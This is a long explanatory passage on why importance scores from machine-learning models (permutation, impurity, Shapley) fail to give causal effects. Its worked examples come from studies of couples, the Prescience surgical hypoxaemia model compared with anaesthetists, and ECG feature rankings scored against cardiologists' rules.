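A fitted model can sometimes estimate a causal effect, but not through its importance scores. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, discuss the partial dependence plot, which shows how a model's average prediction changes with one variable. To draw it for conflict, an analyst gives everyone in the data the same level of conflict, leaves their other variables unchanged and averages the predictions, then repeats this for each level. Zhao and Hastie point out that this calculation matches a formula the computer scientist Judea Pearl published in 1993 for estimating causal effects from observational data. The plot shows a causal effect if the model predicts well and its other variables meet certain conditions.

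The other variables must account for all confounders. Zhao and Hastie illustrate this with 39,797 articles from the news site Mashable. Articles with very emotional titles had up to 30% more shares, but the difference was no more than 10% once the model held the other variables constant. Even the smaller figure could include the effect of a confounder that nobody recorded.

None of the other variables may be a consequence of the variable under study, which rules out mediators and effects of the outcome. Holding a mediator constant can reverse the result, as it does with house prices around Boston. Prices rise with distance from the main employment centres, but a random forest that holds crime and other features of the district constant predicts that they fall, especially very close to the centres. People may pay more to live near work but less for city districts because of features such as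 crime. The total effect of distance, which includes its effects through these features, has the opposite sign to its direct effect with the features held constant.

Including every available variable is therefore unsafe, and not only because of mediators. Suppose money worries cause depression, frequent rows lower satisfaction, and both money worries and rows lead couples to seek counselling. Among couples in counselling, those without money worries are more likely to have frequent rows, because they must have had some other reason to seek help. Adding counselling to the model creates a link between depression and rows, and distorts the estimated effect of depression on satisfaction.

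The data must also include people with different values of the variable under study at every combination of the other variables, a condition called overlap. If nearly everyone who feels unappreciated also quarrels constantly, the data contain few unappreciated people in peaceful relationships. The forest still predicts how satisfied such people would be, but from few examples.

Researchers cannot fully confirm these conditions from data. Zhao and Hastie say that the causal assumptions in their examples are subjective judgements, and that the plots should not replace an experiment or a carefully designed observational study. Many of the variables in the studies of couples would fail the second condition, since depression, conflict and appreciation probably affect one another.

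### Why the score still lacks a size and a direction

Even if the conditions hold, an importance score depends on how much a cause varies as well as on the size of its effect. In the formula for an ideal model, a cause with a coefficient of 1 and a variance of 1 scores 2, and so does a cause with a coefficient of 2 and a variance of 0.25. If researchers recruit only university graduates, education will vary less and its score will fall, though its effect on each person may be the same.

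The score can also be high when the average effect is zero. Suppose discussing problems right away raises satisfaction by one point for half of the couples and lowers it by one point for the other half. If the variable has a variance of 1 and the model can tell the two halves apart, the variable's permutation importance is 2, but its partial dependence plot is flat because the gains and losses cancel.

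The score also doesn't show which way the influence runs, as with the votes that predicted party in Congress. In Zhao and Hastie's example, students' grades depend on how many hours they study. If the relation is linear and both variables have a variance of 1, hours are as important for predicting grades as grades are for predicting hours. Both importance scores equal twice the square of the correlation.

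Joel and colleagues state alongside their rankings that forests give neither the size nor the direction of an effect. Yet they recommend that future theories assume larger effects for the variables that ranked highly. Their rates are even further from effect sizes than ordinary importance scores, because they are based only on how often a program kept a variable.

### Importance as a guide to who benefits

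A causal forest estimates how much a chosen treatment changes the outcome for different people. Rehill (2024), in *How Do Applied Researchers Use the Causal Forest?*, reviewed 133 applied papers and describes the usual method:

1. Predict each person's outcome from the other variables with a random forest, and subtract the prediction from the actual outcome.
2. Predict in the same way whether each person received the treatment, and subtract again.
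3. Grow a new forest on the remainders, choosing splits that separate people whom the treatment helped more from those whom it helped less.
4. Estimate the effect for a new person from the treated and untreated people who often end up in the same final groups.

The first two steps remove the influence of recorded confounders. A variable is important in the last forest if the treatment's effect varies with it. If a relationship course helped depressed people as much as everyone else, depression would have no importance in that forest, however much it lowered satisfaction.

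*Variable importance for causal forests* (Bénard and Josse, 2025) defines a variable's importance as the share of the variation in treatment effects that the other variables cannot account for. In one simulation, a coin toss decided who received the treatment. Two variables changed the treatment effect, with true scores of 0.74 and 0.26, and the method estimated 0.77 and 0.25. Two others influenced the outcome but not the treatment effect, and scored 0.001 each.

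The method grows the forest again without the variable under test. If that variable is a confounder, removing it from every step would bring back the bias the forest was meant to avoid. Bénard and Josse therefore keep it in the first two steps and remove it only from the third. This is enough if the confounder does not change the treatment's effect. If it does, the method needs a correction, because the remaining forest can give too much weight to some people's treatment effects. In a simulation designed to make this problem severe, one confounder caused all the differences in benefit, so its true score was 1. The method gave 0.98 with the correction and 1.57 without it. The correction made little difference in the other simulations where they examined it.

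The standard software, an R package called grf, instead counts how often the trees split on each variable. In another simulation, it gave 0.12 to a variable with no effect on anything, because that variable had a correlation of 0.9 with an influential one. It gave only 0.11 to a variable with a true score of 0.26. Bénard and Josse's method ranked the two correctly. But in a harder simulation, their method gave about 0.15 to two variables that did not change the treatment's effect, because its first step had not fully removed their complicated influence on the outcome. It also gives low scores to two variables that carry the same information, such as a weight in both kilograms and pounds.

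A causal forest's estimates can also be read as causal only if certain conditions hold. Of the papers Rehill reviewed, 54 used experiments and 72 relied on adjusting for recorded variables. Only 23 reported checking overlap, and 18 looked for signs of missing confounders, for example by testing whether a made-up treatment appeared to work.

### The case for ranking anyway

A counsellor who only wants to know who is unhappy now does not need causes, and neither does the insurer forecasting deaths. A short questionnaire can include questions about appreciation even if appreciation is only another name for satisfaction. The forests would be much less useful for finding couples who are about to become unhappy, because they could hardly predict changes in satisfaction.

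Rankings can also help researchers choose what to study. Joel and colleagues point out that reviews of published work share its bias toward certain theories and positive results. They registered their analysis plans in advance and included every eligible measure in each data set, so variables that no theory favoured had a similar chance to rank highly. Zhao and Hastie think that plots from a fitted model can suggest causal hypotheses for a better-designed study to test. Vowels accepts that machine learning is valuable for prediction, and for estimating effects when researchers already know the causal structure, but objects to using importance scores to decide which variables deserve attention.

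A low importance score can mislead a researcher more than a high one, because the researcher may drop a cause whose effect runs through another variable in the model. A high score at least gives the researcher something to investigate, even if the variable turns out to duplicate the outcome. Researchers can reduce the risk of dropping a real cause by grouping variables by when they arise and adding the groups in order, from childhood and education to current feelings about the partner. Each variable then gets a score before its likely consequences enter the model, although this requires some knowledge of the order.

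Better measurements would also help. Of the 1,149 relationship variables that Joel and colleagues tested, 99.4% were people's own ratings on a numerical scale. Kim and colleagues suggest also asking about concrete events, and comparing people's answers with reports from partners, other informants or observers.

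## Low oxygen in surgery as ranked by a model and by anaesthetists

Researchers at the University of Washington studied Prescience, a system that predicts low blood oxygen, or hypoxaemia, in patients under general anaesthetic. They compared its ranking of variables with one that anaesthetists gave in a survey and another estimated from the anaesthetists' own predictions.

### Three rankings of one risk

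Prescience is a gradient-boosted tree ensemble trained on the records of 53,126 procedures. The records came from two Seattle hospitals, the University of Washington Medical Center and Harborview Medical Center, according to a University of Washington announcement (2018). Two of Prescience's developers, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, introduced the SHAP software in 2017.

Before an operation, Prescience uses 3,797 variables, such as age, weight and words from the notes, to estimate the risk that the patient's blood oxygen saturation will fall to 92% or less at some point during surgery. During the operation, it uses 3,905 variables, including monitor readings, to estimate the risk of this happening in the next five minutes.

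1. They calculated each variable's Shapley importance in Prescience and averaged it over many procedures.
2. They asked four anaesthetists, who had not yet used Prescience, to list the factors they considered most important, and merged the answers. This gave the stated importance.
3. They showed recorded cases to five anaesthetists on a website and collected 198 predictions for before surgery and 523 for moments during it. They then trained a second boosted-tree model to reproduce these predictions and calculated Shapley importance in that model. This gave the inferred importance.

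The anaesthetists had an AUC of 0.659 on the 523 moments during surgery (Erion, Chen and colleagues, 2017, *Anesthesiologist-level forecasting of hypoxemia with only SpO2 data using deep learning*). Prescience alone did better. According to the university, when the anaesthetists could also see its prediction and explanation, they improved by 12% during surgery and 16% before it, and told dangerous cases from safe ones nearly 80% of the time. If these percentages are points of AUC, Prescience raised the anaesthetists' score during surgery to about 0.78, and their unaided score before surgery was about 0.6.

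The three rankings agreed fairly well. Prescience linked obesity, age and severe illness to a higher risk before surgery, and more oxygen in the inhaled gas to a lower risk during it, as anaesthetists would expect. Two notable differences concerned current blood oxygen and lung disease.

### Why current blood oxygen mattered more to the model

During surgery, Prescience depended heavily on the patient's recent oxygen readings. The anaesthetists also used these readings, but in the ranking inferred for them, exhaled carbon dioxide and peak ventilator pressure had about as much weight.

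Erion and colleagues trained a neural network on oxygen readings alone, using one hour of readings per case at one per minute. On the same 523 moments it had an AUC of 0.731, clearly better than the anaesthetists, who could see everything the operating room had recorded. So the model's heavy weighting of oxygen was probably justified for forecasting. Erion and colleagues wonder whether the anaesthetists would have done better with less to look at.

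How cases were selected may explain part of the difference. Erion and colleagues left out moments when oxygen had dropped below 95% in the previous ten minutes, and the Prescience team also chose cases that would be hard to predict. Every patient therefore looked fine on the measure anaesthetists watch most closely. A doctor may treat 95% and 99% as equally normal and look elsewhere for signs of trouble, while a model trained on millions of moments can learn that 95% is much closer to 92% than 99% is.

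Erion and colleagues also point out that anaesthetists train to manage unconscious patients, not to forecast their oxygen levels. The outcome is the oxygen reading a few minutes later, so the current reading is bound to predict it well, but it does not explain why oxygen is about to fall. A blocked breathing tube, stiff lungs or a poor ventilator setting would all act by lowering oxygen in the blood. The current reading is then a mediator, and it takes importance from the causes behind it, as conflict may do with depression in the studies of couples. Pressure and carbon dioxide give an anaesthetist better clues about what to fix.

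### Lung disease that the records barely contained

The anaesthetists' stated list for before surgery ranked lung disease second and asthma fourth, but neither was important in Prescience. The team explains that the hospitals' anaesthesia records did not capture the two conditions well, so this difference is not evidence that the anaesthetists were wrong. A model cannot learn much from a condition that is missing from the records of many patients who have it. Similarly, the inaccurate smoking questionnaire lost its importance to cotinine.

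Lung disease may still have influenced the model's predictions indirectly. Prescience predicted a higher risk when the pressure of exhaled carbon dioxide was below 35 millimetres of mercury. The team says this may reflect an underlying illness, such as chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, that affects both carbon dioxide and oxygen. If so, the importance of exhaled carbon dioxide in the model's ranking includes part of the importance of lung disease, the anaesthetists' second factor.

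The team gives other possible causes of low carbon dioxide, including a blocked airway and a ventilator that is moving too much air, sometimes on purpose. These causes call for different responses. If the cause is illness, slowing the ventilator would bring carbon dioxide back to normal without treating the patient, and might reduce the oxygen supply.

### The hospital as a variable

The hospital where a patient had surgery strongly influenced the model's prediction before the operation. The team attributes this to Harborview being a major trauma centre, because injured patients are more susceptible to hypoxaemia. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals* (Chen, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes an academic medical centre and a trauma centre that are very probably the same two hospitals.

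| | Academic centre | Trauma centre |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 29,035 | 28,136 |
| Women | 57% | 38% |
| Emergencies | 7.65% | 15.31% |
| Moments followed by hypoxaemia within five minutes | 1.09% | 2.19% |

Emergencies alone cannot account for the difference between the hospitals, although both emergencies and hypoxaemia are twice as common at the trauma centre, which seems to support the team's explanation. If each kind of operation carried the same risk in both hospitals and both kinds lasted equally long, hypoxaemia would have to follow about 14% of moments in emergencies and practically none in planned operations to match the figures. That is hard to believe, so the hospital is probably also a proxy for other differences, such as injury severity, equipment or how staff set the ventilators.

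The hospital stopped mattering once the model had live readings. The team presumes this is because the readings captured the differences in risk. This would happen if the hospital were only a proxy for sicker patients. It would also happen if staff habits affected oxygen through settings that the monitors record, in which case the hospital would have a real effect, mediated by those settings.

The team suggests that a hospital with more hypoxaemia may need more resources, and for planning the cause hardly matters. But a third hospital could not use this part of the model, because its patients would belong to neither category.

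The model rated eye operations as low-risk, although many of the patients are old and have other illnesses. It rated operations on fractures as slightly riskier than average. The team suggests that each type of procedure stands for a combination of risks.

### Does a fifth of the risk mean that many events are preventable?

The team assumed that anaesthetists anticipate 15% of hypoxaemia events while the patient's oxygen is still at 95% or more, and estimated that with Prescience they might anticipate 30%. Across 30 million operations a year in the United States, that would be 2.4 million more events anticipated. About 20% of the predicted risk came from drugs and settings under the anaesthetist's control, so the team inferred that a large portion of these events may be preventable. The university went further in its announcement, estimating that doctors could "anticipate and prevent" 2.4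 million more cases.

The number of events is uncertain. If 2.4 million events are 15% of the total, there are 16 million a year, or about one for every two operations. Chen and colleagues instead assume 10 million operations with about 2.3 events each, or 23 million events.

The team inferred too much from the 20% share. Suppose a patient has a predicted risk of 10%, and 2 percentage points of it come from a ventilator setting. If the setting causes those 2 points, correcting it lowers the risk to 8% and prevents one event in five. Preventing one in five of all 2.4 million events would avoid 480,000, which is worthwhile but not a large portion.

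The setting may not cause those 2 points. Prescience predicted a higher risk when the inhaled gas contained less than 40% oxygen, which makes physiological sense, but the risk also rose at high oxygen levels. The team thinks confounding could explain the rise at high levels. Anaesthetists probably give more oxygen to patients they are worried about, so a high setting is a sign of danger, as norepinephrine is in intensive care. Lowering the oxygen would make these patients worse.

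The share can also be too small, because a variable that hardly varies scores low however large its effect. Education would score low in a study of university graduates, for example. If every anaesthetist used the same harmful setting, that setting would score zero, even though changing it might prevent more events than any other change.

The anaesthetists in the study judged recorded cases and could not treat anyone, and the team says that trials during live operations are still needed. Wang, Song and Wang (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, report that SHAP has become the dominant method for explaining such models and credit it with identifying targets that anaesthetists can modify. Such claims remain common, but they do not establish that modifying those targets would help the patient.

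### Two identical variables

Many of Prescience's thousands of variables are closely related. For example, it summarises each monitor reading over several spans of time, so the same oxygen level appears in several columns. Different versions of Shapley importance divide the credit among such variables differently, so the scores depend on which version the software calculates.

Suppose a patient has one oxygen sensor on a finger and another on an ear. Each records 1 for low oxygen and 0 for normal, the two always agree, and half of all readings are 1. The model's prediction is the finger reading, and it ignores the ear reading. When both sensors show 1, the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0.5, which leaves a difference of 0.5 to divide between the sensors.

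As in the example of the eight patients, the method adds the variables in every order. The question is what to do with a variable that is not yet known. Interventional Shapley importance fills it in with values from all patients, whatever the known variables are. Observational Shapley importance uses only values that fit the known ones. (Other papers call these versions marginal and conditional.)

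If only the ear reading is known, the interventional version draws the finger reading from all patients, half of whom have a 1. The average prediction stays at 0.5, so the ear reading gets no credit. The observational version draws the finger reading only from patients with a 1 on the ear, who all have a 1 on the finger too. The prediction rises from 0.5 to 1, and the ear reading gets credit for the increase.

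| Order | Finger, interventional | Ear, interventional | Finger, observational | Ear, observational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finger, then ear | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ear, then finger | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The interventional version gives the unused ear sensor no credit, while the observational version gives it half. Both results are defensible, because unplugging the ear sensor would not change this model's predictions, but someone who could see only the ear sensor would know exactly what the model would predict.

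Prescience's explanations combine related variables into groups, so it matters less how credit is split among several summaries of the same oxygen reading. Grouping does not settle how credit is split between oxygen and carbon dioxide, which are related but in separate groups.

### The debate over the right version

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue for the interventional version, using an example like that of the two sensors. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP by the observational version and used the interventional one as an approximation that was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues reply that the interventional version is the correct definition. The numbers entered into a model cause its output, whatever causes what in the patient. Each number can be changed while the rest stay the same, so the effect of an input on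 the output can be calculated without any medical knowledge.

They also tested the two versions on simulated linear models, and the interventional scores came closer to the true contributions. But they defined a variable's true contribution as its coefficient multiplied by its distance from the average, which is exactly its interventional score in a linear model. The test therefore could not have favoured the observational version.

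Chen, Janizek and colleagues, including Lundberg and Lee, argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the choice between interventional and observational scores depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model on a health survey of 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not in the model, so its interventional score was zero. The observational method gave it some credit because it is related to the variables in the model, and gave those variables less.

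They argue for the interventional version with the example of a loan applicant who wants to know what to change. They trained a model to predict default, ranked each applicant's variables by both versions, and then moved as many as ten variables to their averages, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. Much of this result follows from the algebra, since in a linear model the interventional score measures how much the prediction changes when a variable moves to its average. The result also concerns only the model's prediction, so an applicant who changed one of these variables might get the loan and still be just as likely to default.

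To support the observational version, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with leukaemia and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. A lasso model, which uses a penalty like RuleFit's, tends to keep one gene from a related group and drop the others. The observational ranking found more of the 40 genes because it included some that the model had dropped. A model whose penalty spreads its weights over related genes worked about as well with the simpler interventional scores. It trained in seconds, while the observational calculation took six hours.

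The interventional version relies on predictions for impossible cases, which produced the house prices of around −1,000 in the Boston data. The observational version needs a second model of how all the variables are related, and errors in that model affect the scores. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes both problems and explains why someone might still want to credit a variable the model doesn't use. If a lender leaves ethnicity out of its model but uses the applicant's neighbourhood, an observational score for ethnicity can reveal that neighbourhood is acting as a proxy, while the interventional score for ethnicity would be zero.

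By 2026, it was common to say that the choice between interventional and observational Shapley values depends on the question. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends the interventional version for finding faults in a model and the observational version for measuring what predicts the outcome. Many users accept the default setting, and *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of the SHAP software for trees use the interventional version by default. Several programs now calculate the observational version, including shapr, a package its developers described in 2025. But the observational version lacks established confidence intervals, so users cannot easily tell a real difference between two variables from noise.

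People may also prefer the version that is easier to follow. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity ratings to a variant that draws the unknown variables separately, as if they were unrelated. Drawing them separately makes impossible cases even more common.

Other researchers have added versions, some of which use causal information. A 2026 paper on gene data, *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, scored one simulation in three ways. In the simulation, gene activity influenced a second variable, D, and both helped to predict the outcome. The asymmetric version counts only the orders in which causes come before their effects.

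| Share of the outcome's variance credited to | Interventional | Observational | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Gene activity | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Two other variables | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

The genes' share more than quadruples, from well behind D to well ahead of it, although the data and the explained variance are the same in every column. The asymmetric version credits the cause for its effect through the mediator, but the user has to supply the causal order, which the data do not contain.

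*RelShap* (2026) applies a similar idea to variables calculated from others. In its two-variable example, half of the calculated variable's credit moves to the original. *cc-Shapley* (2026) gives no importance to a variable that is unrelated to the outcome but helps to interpret another, such as carbohydrate intake beside a glucose reading. *MinShap* (2026) addresses a chain of causes in which the first adds nothing once the last is known. The first still gets a positive Shapley value, because it adds something when variables are added in an order that puts it early. This is a fault for MinShap's purpose, which is to discard redundant variables, but a researcher looking for causes might find it useful.

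For Prescience, the interventional version would suit an engineer checking whether the model relies on the hospital, and the observational version would suit an anaesthetist looking for signs that come before hypoxaemia. To decide which setting to change, the anaesthetist would also need to know the causal order, which the records do not show.

### Do people know what they weigh?

The ranking inferred for anaesthetists is also a set of importance scores from a tree ensemble, so it has the same weaknesses and may not show how they really think. The team used the same variables as for Prescience, so its preoperative data had 198 predictions and 3,797 variables. The team repeated the training on 20 resamples to show how much the scores varied, but resampling cannot correct for credit given to one variable that belongs to a related one. The clinicians' ratings of rules in the intensive-care study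 had a similar problem, because the rules limited which variables could influence the ratings.

Psychologists have long compared the weights people say they give to different factors with the weights inferred from their judgements. They ask a person to judge many cases and fit a regression to the judgements. The person also reports their own weights, for example by dividing 100 points among the factors. In a 1971 review, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein concluded that people tend to overestimate the weight they give to minor factors and underestimate how much they rely on a few major ones. In 1995, Jonathan Evans and others found something similar when British general practitioners judged whether to prescribe cholesterol-lowering drugs to imaginary patients. The doctors tended to name more factors than a regression on their judgements could detect.

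This research gives a reason to distrust the anaesthetists' stated list, but the inferred ranking does not show the same reliance on a few major factors. It spreads the weight over oxygen, carbon dioxide and ventilator pressure. This may be because one model was trained on all the anaesthetists' predictions. If one anaesthetist relied almost entirely on oxygen, another on carbon dioxide and a third on pressure, the model would give each factor a moderate score and would not describe any of the three anaesthetists.

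The importance people state can also differ from the importance inferred from their predictions when they understand their own reasoning perfectly well. Suppose an anaesthetist adds 30 points to her estimate of risk if a patient has a severe lung disease, which one in 50 of her patients has, and 10 points if a patient is overweight, as half of them are. The average absolute Shapley score is the number of points multiplied by 2 × *q* × (1 − *q*), where *q* is the share of patients with the condition. Lung disease scores 1.2 and being overweight scores 5. She would probably say that lung disease matters most, because it changes her estimate most when it is present. A model of her predictions would rank it second, because few of her patients have it.

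A more direct test would be to show anaesthetists pairs of invented cases that differ in only one fact, such as the carbon dioxide reading, and measure how much their estimates change. This would give a separate set of weights for each anaesthetist. Because the researcher would decide which facts vary together, the effect of one variable would not be attributed to a related one.

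## Importance rankings of heartbeat measurements scored against cardiologists' criteria

The anaesthetists had no written rule for forecasting low oxygen, so the researchers had to infer what they relied on. Cardiologists do have written rules for reading an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. In *ECG Feature Importance Rankings*, Mehari, Sundar and colleagues (2024) trained models to recognise three heart disorders, then checked whether 20 ways of ranking variables put the measurements named in three of these rules at the top. In a companion study, *Multi-Class ECG Feature Importance Rankings*, Aston, Mehari and colleagues (2022) mixed the three disorders, which made the task harder.

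### Three disorders and their rules

Each heartbeat leaves a series of waves on an ECG. The small P wave appears as an electrical signal spreads through the upper chambers of the heart, the sharp QRS complex as it spreads through the lower chambers, and the T wave as the lower chambers recover. The QRS complex has a dip (Q), a peak (R) and a second dip (S), and some recordings show a second peak (R′). Twelve leads, with names such as I, aVL and V1, record the same beat from different angles.

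| Disorder | What goes wrong | Measurements in the rule |
|---|---|---|
| First-degree atrioventricular block | The signal passes slowly from the upper to the lower chambers | 1: the PR interval, from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex (over 200 milliseconds) |
| Right bundle branch block | The fast pathway to the right lower chamber fails, and the signal arrives late through the muscle | 7: QRS duration (over 120 milliseconds) and six wave heights |
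| Left bundle branch block | The same happens on the left | 14: QRS duration (over 120 milliseconds) and 13 wave heights |

The recordings came from PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,837 ten-second ECGs. Mehari and colleagues compared recordings of each disorder separately with an equal number of healthy recordings, using 1,592 recordings for first-degree block, 1,074 for right block and 1,072 for left block. Software from the University of Glasgow measured each ECG, and the researchers kept 117 measurements that a cardiologist typically considers. Aston and colleagues took 500 recordings of each disorder and 500 healthy ones, and ranked the variables by how well they separated each group from the other three.

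### Twenty rankings and one score

Fifteen of the 20 rankings came from trained models. For a random forest, a boosted-tree ensemble, a logistic regression and a neural network, the researchers calculated permutation importance, Shapley importance and LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction and uses that model's weights as importance scores. They added the forest's impurity importance, the weights of the logistic regression and a ranking from a fifth kind of model, a Gaussian process. The other five rankings needed no trained model, and two of them scored each measurement separately, one with a chi-square test and the other by AUC.

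The score uses only the top five measurements in a ranking. A measurement from the cardiologists' rule earns 5 points in first place, 4 in second, and so on down to 1 in fifth. The researchers divide the total by 15 and multiply by 100, so a ranking with such measurements in first, second and fourth place scores 100 × (5 + 4 + 2)/15, or about 73. A second version also gives points for any measurement whose correlation with one in the rule is at least 0.7 or at most −0.7.

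Mehari and colleagues do not report what a random ranking would score. On average it would score 6 points for right block and 12 for left, the percentages of the 117 measurements that count as correct. Counting correlated measurements as correct too adds three measurements for right block and 28 for left, which raises the averages to 9 and 36.

### Results by disorder

All 20 methods ranked the PR interval first for first-degree block. The table shows the scores of ten methods for the other two disorders, averaged over five runs.

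| Method | Right block | Left block | Left block, with correlated measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, impurity | 79 | 31 | 97 |
| Forest, Shapley | 72 | 33 | 94 |
| Forest, LIME | 82 | 33 | 92 |
| Forest, permutation | 33 | 33 | 40 |
| Boosted trees, permutation | 43 | 33 | 60 |
| Logistic regression, weights | 93 | 33 | 60 |
| Logistic regression, permutation | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Neural network, permutation | 10 | 0 | 5 |
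| Gaussian process | 60 | 60 | 67 |
| Chi-square test | 87 | 33 | 100 |

Many methods scored 33 for left block because they ranked QRS duration first, which earns 5 of the 15 points. Most of them had no other measurement from the rule in their top five. QRS duration had an AUC of 0.996 for left block, so other measurements can add little to a model that includes it. Counting correlated measurements tripled the scores of the best forest rankings, putting them far above the 36 expected by chance, but the forest's permutation ranking scored only 40.

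The cutoff of 0.7 also makes some of the scoring arbitrary. Many methods ranked the depth of the S wave in lead V2 highly for right block. V2 sits next to V1 on the chest, and the rule includes the S wave in V1. The correlation between the two S-wave measurements was 0.67 in the two-class data, so the V2 measurement counted as incorrect, but in the four-class data the correlation passed the cutoff and the same measurement counted as correct.

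The forest's impurity ranking did well in both studies when measurements correlated with those in the rule also counted, scoring 100 for right block and 80 for left block in the four-class study. It scored 0 for left block in that study when only the rule's own measurements counted, and no method scored above 40. Logistic regression and neural networks ranked the PR interval first in the two-class study but between 5th and 36th in the four-class study. Mehari and colleagues attribute this difference to the fact that the earlier study did not put the measurements on a common scale.

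### Why shuffling did badly in one study and well in the other

Mehari and colleagues conclude that permutation methods generally performed poorly, but this may be due more to the task than to the methods. Their test set was one of the collection's ten parts, which for left block held about 107 recordings, and all five models classified every one correctly. Several measurements separate the two groups almost perfectly, so a model can lose any one of them and still make no mistakes. Many permutation scores would then be exactly zero, and the software would still have to put the tied measurements in some order.

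The published ranks support this. For left block, permutation importance put the same uninformative measurement in 56th place for all four models, in all five runs. Models as different as a forest and a neural network would be unlikely to agree on that unless the software was listing tied measurements in a fixed order. A score of zero correctly measures what the model would lose, as it did for a weight recorded in both kilograms and pounds, but the order of measurements that all score zero doesn't show which are more important.

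In the four-class study, the forest's permutation importance scored 93 for right block, the best of the 16 methods Aston and colleagues tried. Left block also widens the QRS complex, so the AUC of QRS duration for right block fell from 0.99 to 0.77. The model could no longer rely almost entirely on QRS duration and had to combine several measurements, so shuffling one of them probably reduced its accuracy.

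The mixture of disorders also raised the rankings of measurements that are nearly useless alone. The slope of the ST segment (the stretch between the QRS complex and the T wave) in lead V1 reached the top five for first-degree block in three of the 12 rankings that Aston and colleagues compared, although its AUC was only 0.53. Right block lowers this slope and left block raises it, so patients with first-degree block tend to lie in between. A tree can exclude both extremes, but the AUC detects only a shift in one direction.

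### Faults in the answer key

For left block, the two measurements that were worst at separating patients from healthy people were the height of the R wave in lead I (AUC 0.5002) and the height of R′ in lead V6 (0.5009). Mehari and colleagues used them as a second check, in which a good method should rank both near the bottom. But both are among the 14 measurements in the rule, so a method gets a higher main score for ranking them near the top.

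The Gaussian process, for example, had the highest score for left block on the rule's own measurements, 60 points, and 27 of those came from ranking one of these two measurements second.

The cause is probably how the rule was translated into numbers. Cardiologists look for a broad, notched R wave, but a wave's height doesn't show whether it is broad or notched. The selected measurements included heights but nothing that directly describes the shape of the QRS complex. MRMR was at a disadvantage for a different reason. It avoids choosing variables that repeat one another, and the rule lists the same sign in several leads, so MRMR will skip much of the list. It scored 33 for both disorders.

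Even the simplest rule, which defines first-degree block as a PR interval over 200 milliseconds, fits the data imperfectly. By the Glasgow software's measurements, 236 of the 796 recordings labelled as first-degree block had a PR interval of 200 milliseconds or less, including one with an impossible 26, and 23 healthy recordings were over the limit. The rule would therefore classify 84% of the recordings correctly, and the best cutoff, 184 milliseconds, would classify 88% correctly. The forest reached 95.6% on its test set with the help of other measurements. As with the smoking questionnaire, error in the defining measurement allows other measurements to gain importance.

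QRS duration was one of these, reaching the top five in nine of the 20 rankings. It averaged 113 milliseconds in first-degree block and 92 in healthy people. The researchers attribute this to slow conduction further along the pathway, but other heart disease could also explain it. Mehari and colleagues say they used recordings labelled with only the disorder in question. However, they used 796 recordings of first-degree block, and *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset* (Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues, 2020) lists only 797 in the whole collection. The sample must therefore include nearly everyone with the label, whatever other heart conditions they had, and some may also have had a bundle branch block.

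### The T wave in left bundle branch block

The T wave surprised Mehari and colleagues most. Its shape in lead I was in the top five for left block in 12 of the 20 rankings, and its shape in lead V6 was in the top five in 10, although the rule they used mentions only the QRS complex. In lead I, the T wave was a single upright wave in 99% of healthy recordings, and was inverted or began with a dip in 96% of left-block recordings. Telling the two groups apart by this difference alone would be right about 97.5% of the time, averaged over the groups. Impurity importance favours variables with many values, but that bias can't explain the high rank, because the software gives T-wave shape only four possible codes.

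Mehari and colleagues describe the T wave as a sign of left bundle branch block that clinicians do not use, but they took their rule from a German textbook chosen for its simplicity, which leaves the T wave out. The joint American criteria, in *AHA/ACCF/HRS Recommendations for the Standardization and Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram* (Surawicz, Childers and colleagues, 2009), include ST and T waves "usually opposite in direction to QRS", so the sign is usual rather than required. Healio's reference page *Left Bundle Branch Block (LBBB)* also lists ST and T waves.

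T-wave shape could rank high for several reasons, and whether a measurement is a cause or a proxy depends on whether the outcome is the block itself or its label in the database. QRS duration and T-wave shape are both consequences of the block. The block delays the signal, which widens the QRS complex, and muscle activated in an unusual order also recovers in an unusual order, which reverses the T wave. But if a cardiologist measures the QRS complex, ignores the T wave and writes "left bundle branch block", QRS duration influences the label and T-wave shape is only a proxy for QRS duration. The correlation between the two measurements was −0.82, strong enough for one to stand in for the other.

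If T-wave shape is only a proxy for QRS duration, it should lose its importance among patients whose QRS complexes are equally wide. PTB-XL has 789 recordings with a general conduction delay that is neither left nor right block, so researchers could test whether T-wave shape separates these from left block. The four-class study is a partial test because right block also widens the QRS complex. In that study, T-wave shape dropped out of the most common top-five measurements for left block, but other signs of recovery replaced it, namely the height of the T wave in lead V1 and the slope of the ST segment in three leads.

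If the block itself causes the reversed T wave, the reversal should come and go with the block. Surawicz and colleagues note that some conduction disturbances appear only at certain heart rates, so recordings of the same person with and without the block would show whether it does. Even if it does, the T wave may add nothing to a diagnosis that already uses the QRS complex. To justify including it in the rules, researchers would have to show that adding it makes more diagnoses correct, which is impossible in a test where every model already scores 100%.

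The list in Mehari and colleagues' 2023 preprint also included T-wave shape in lead aVR, which the rule does not use. But ECG machines calculate aVR from leads I and II, so a reversal in lead I will often appear in aVR too, and the aVR measurement is not independent evidence for the T wave.

### Labels made with the same rules

The study tests whether a method can recover a rule from examples that people have sorted by that rule. This is a fair test of the method, but it can't show that the rule is medically sound, because a measurement used to define the label will predict the label even if the definition is poor.

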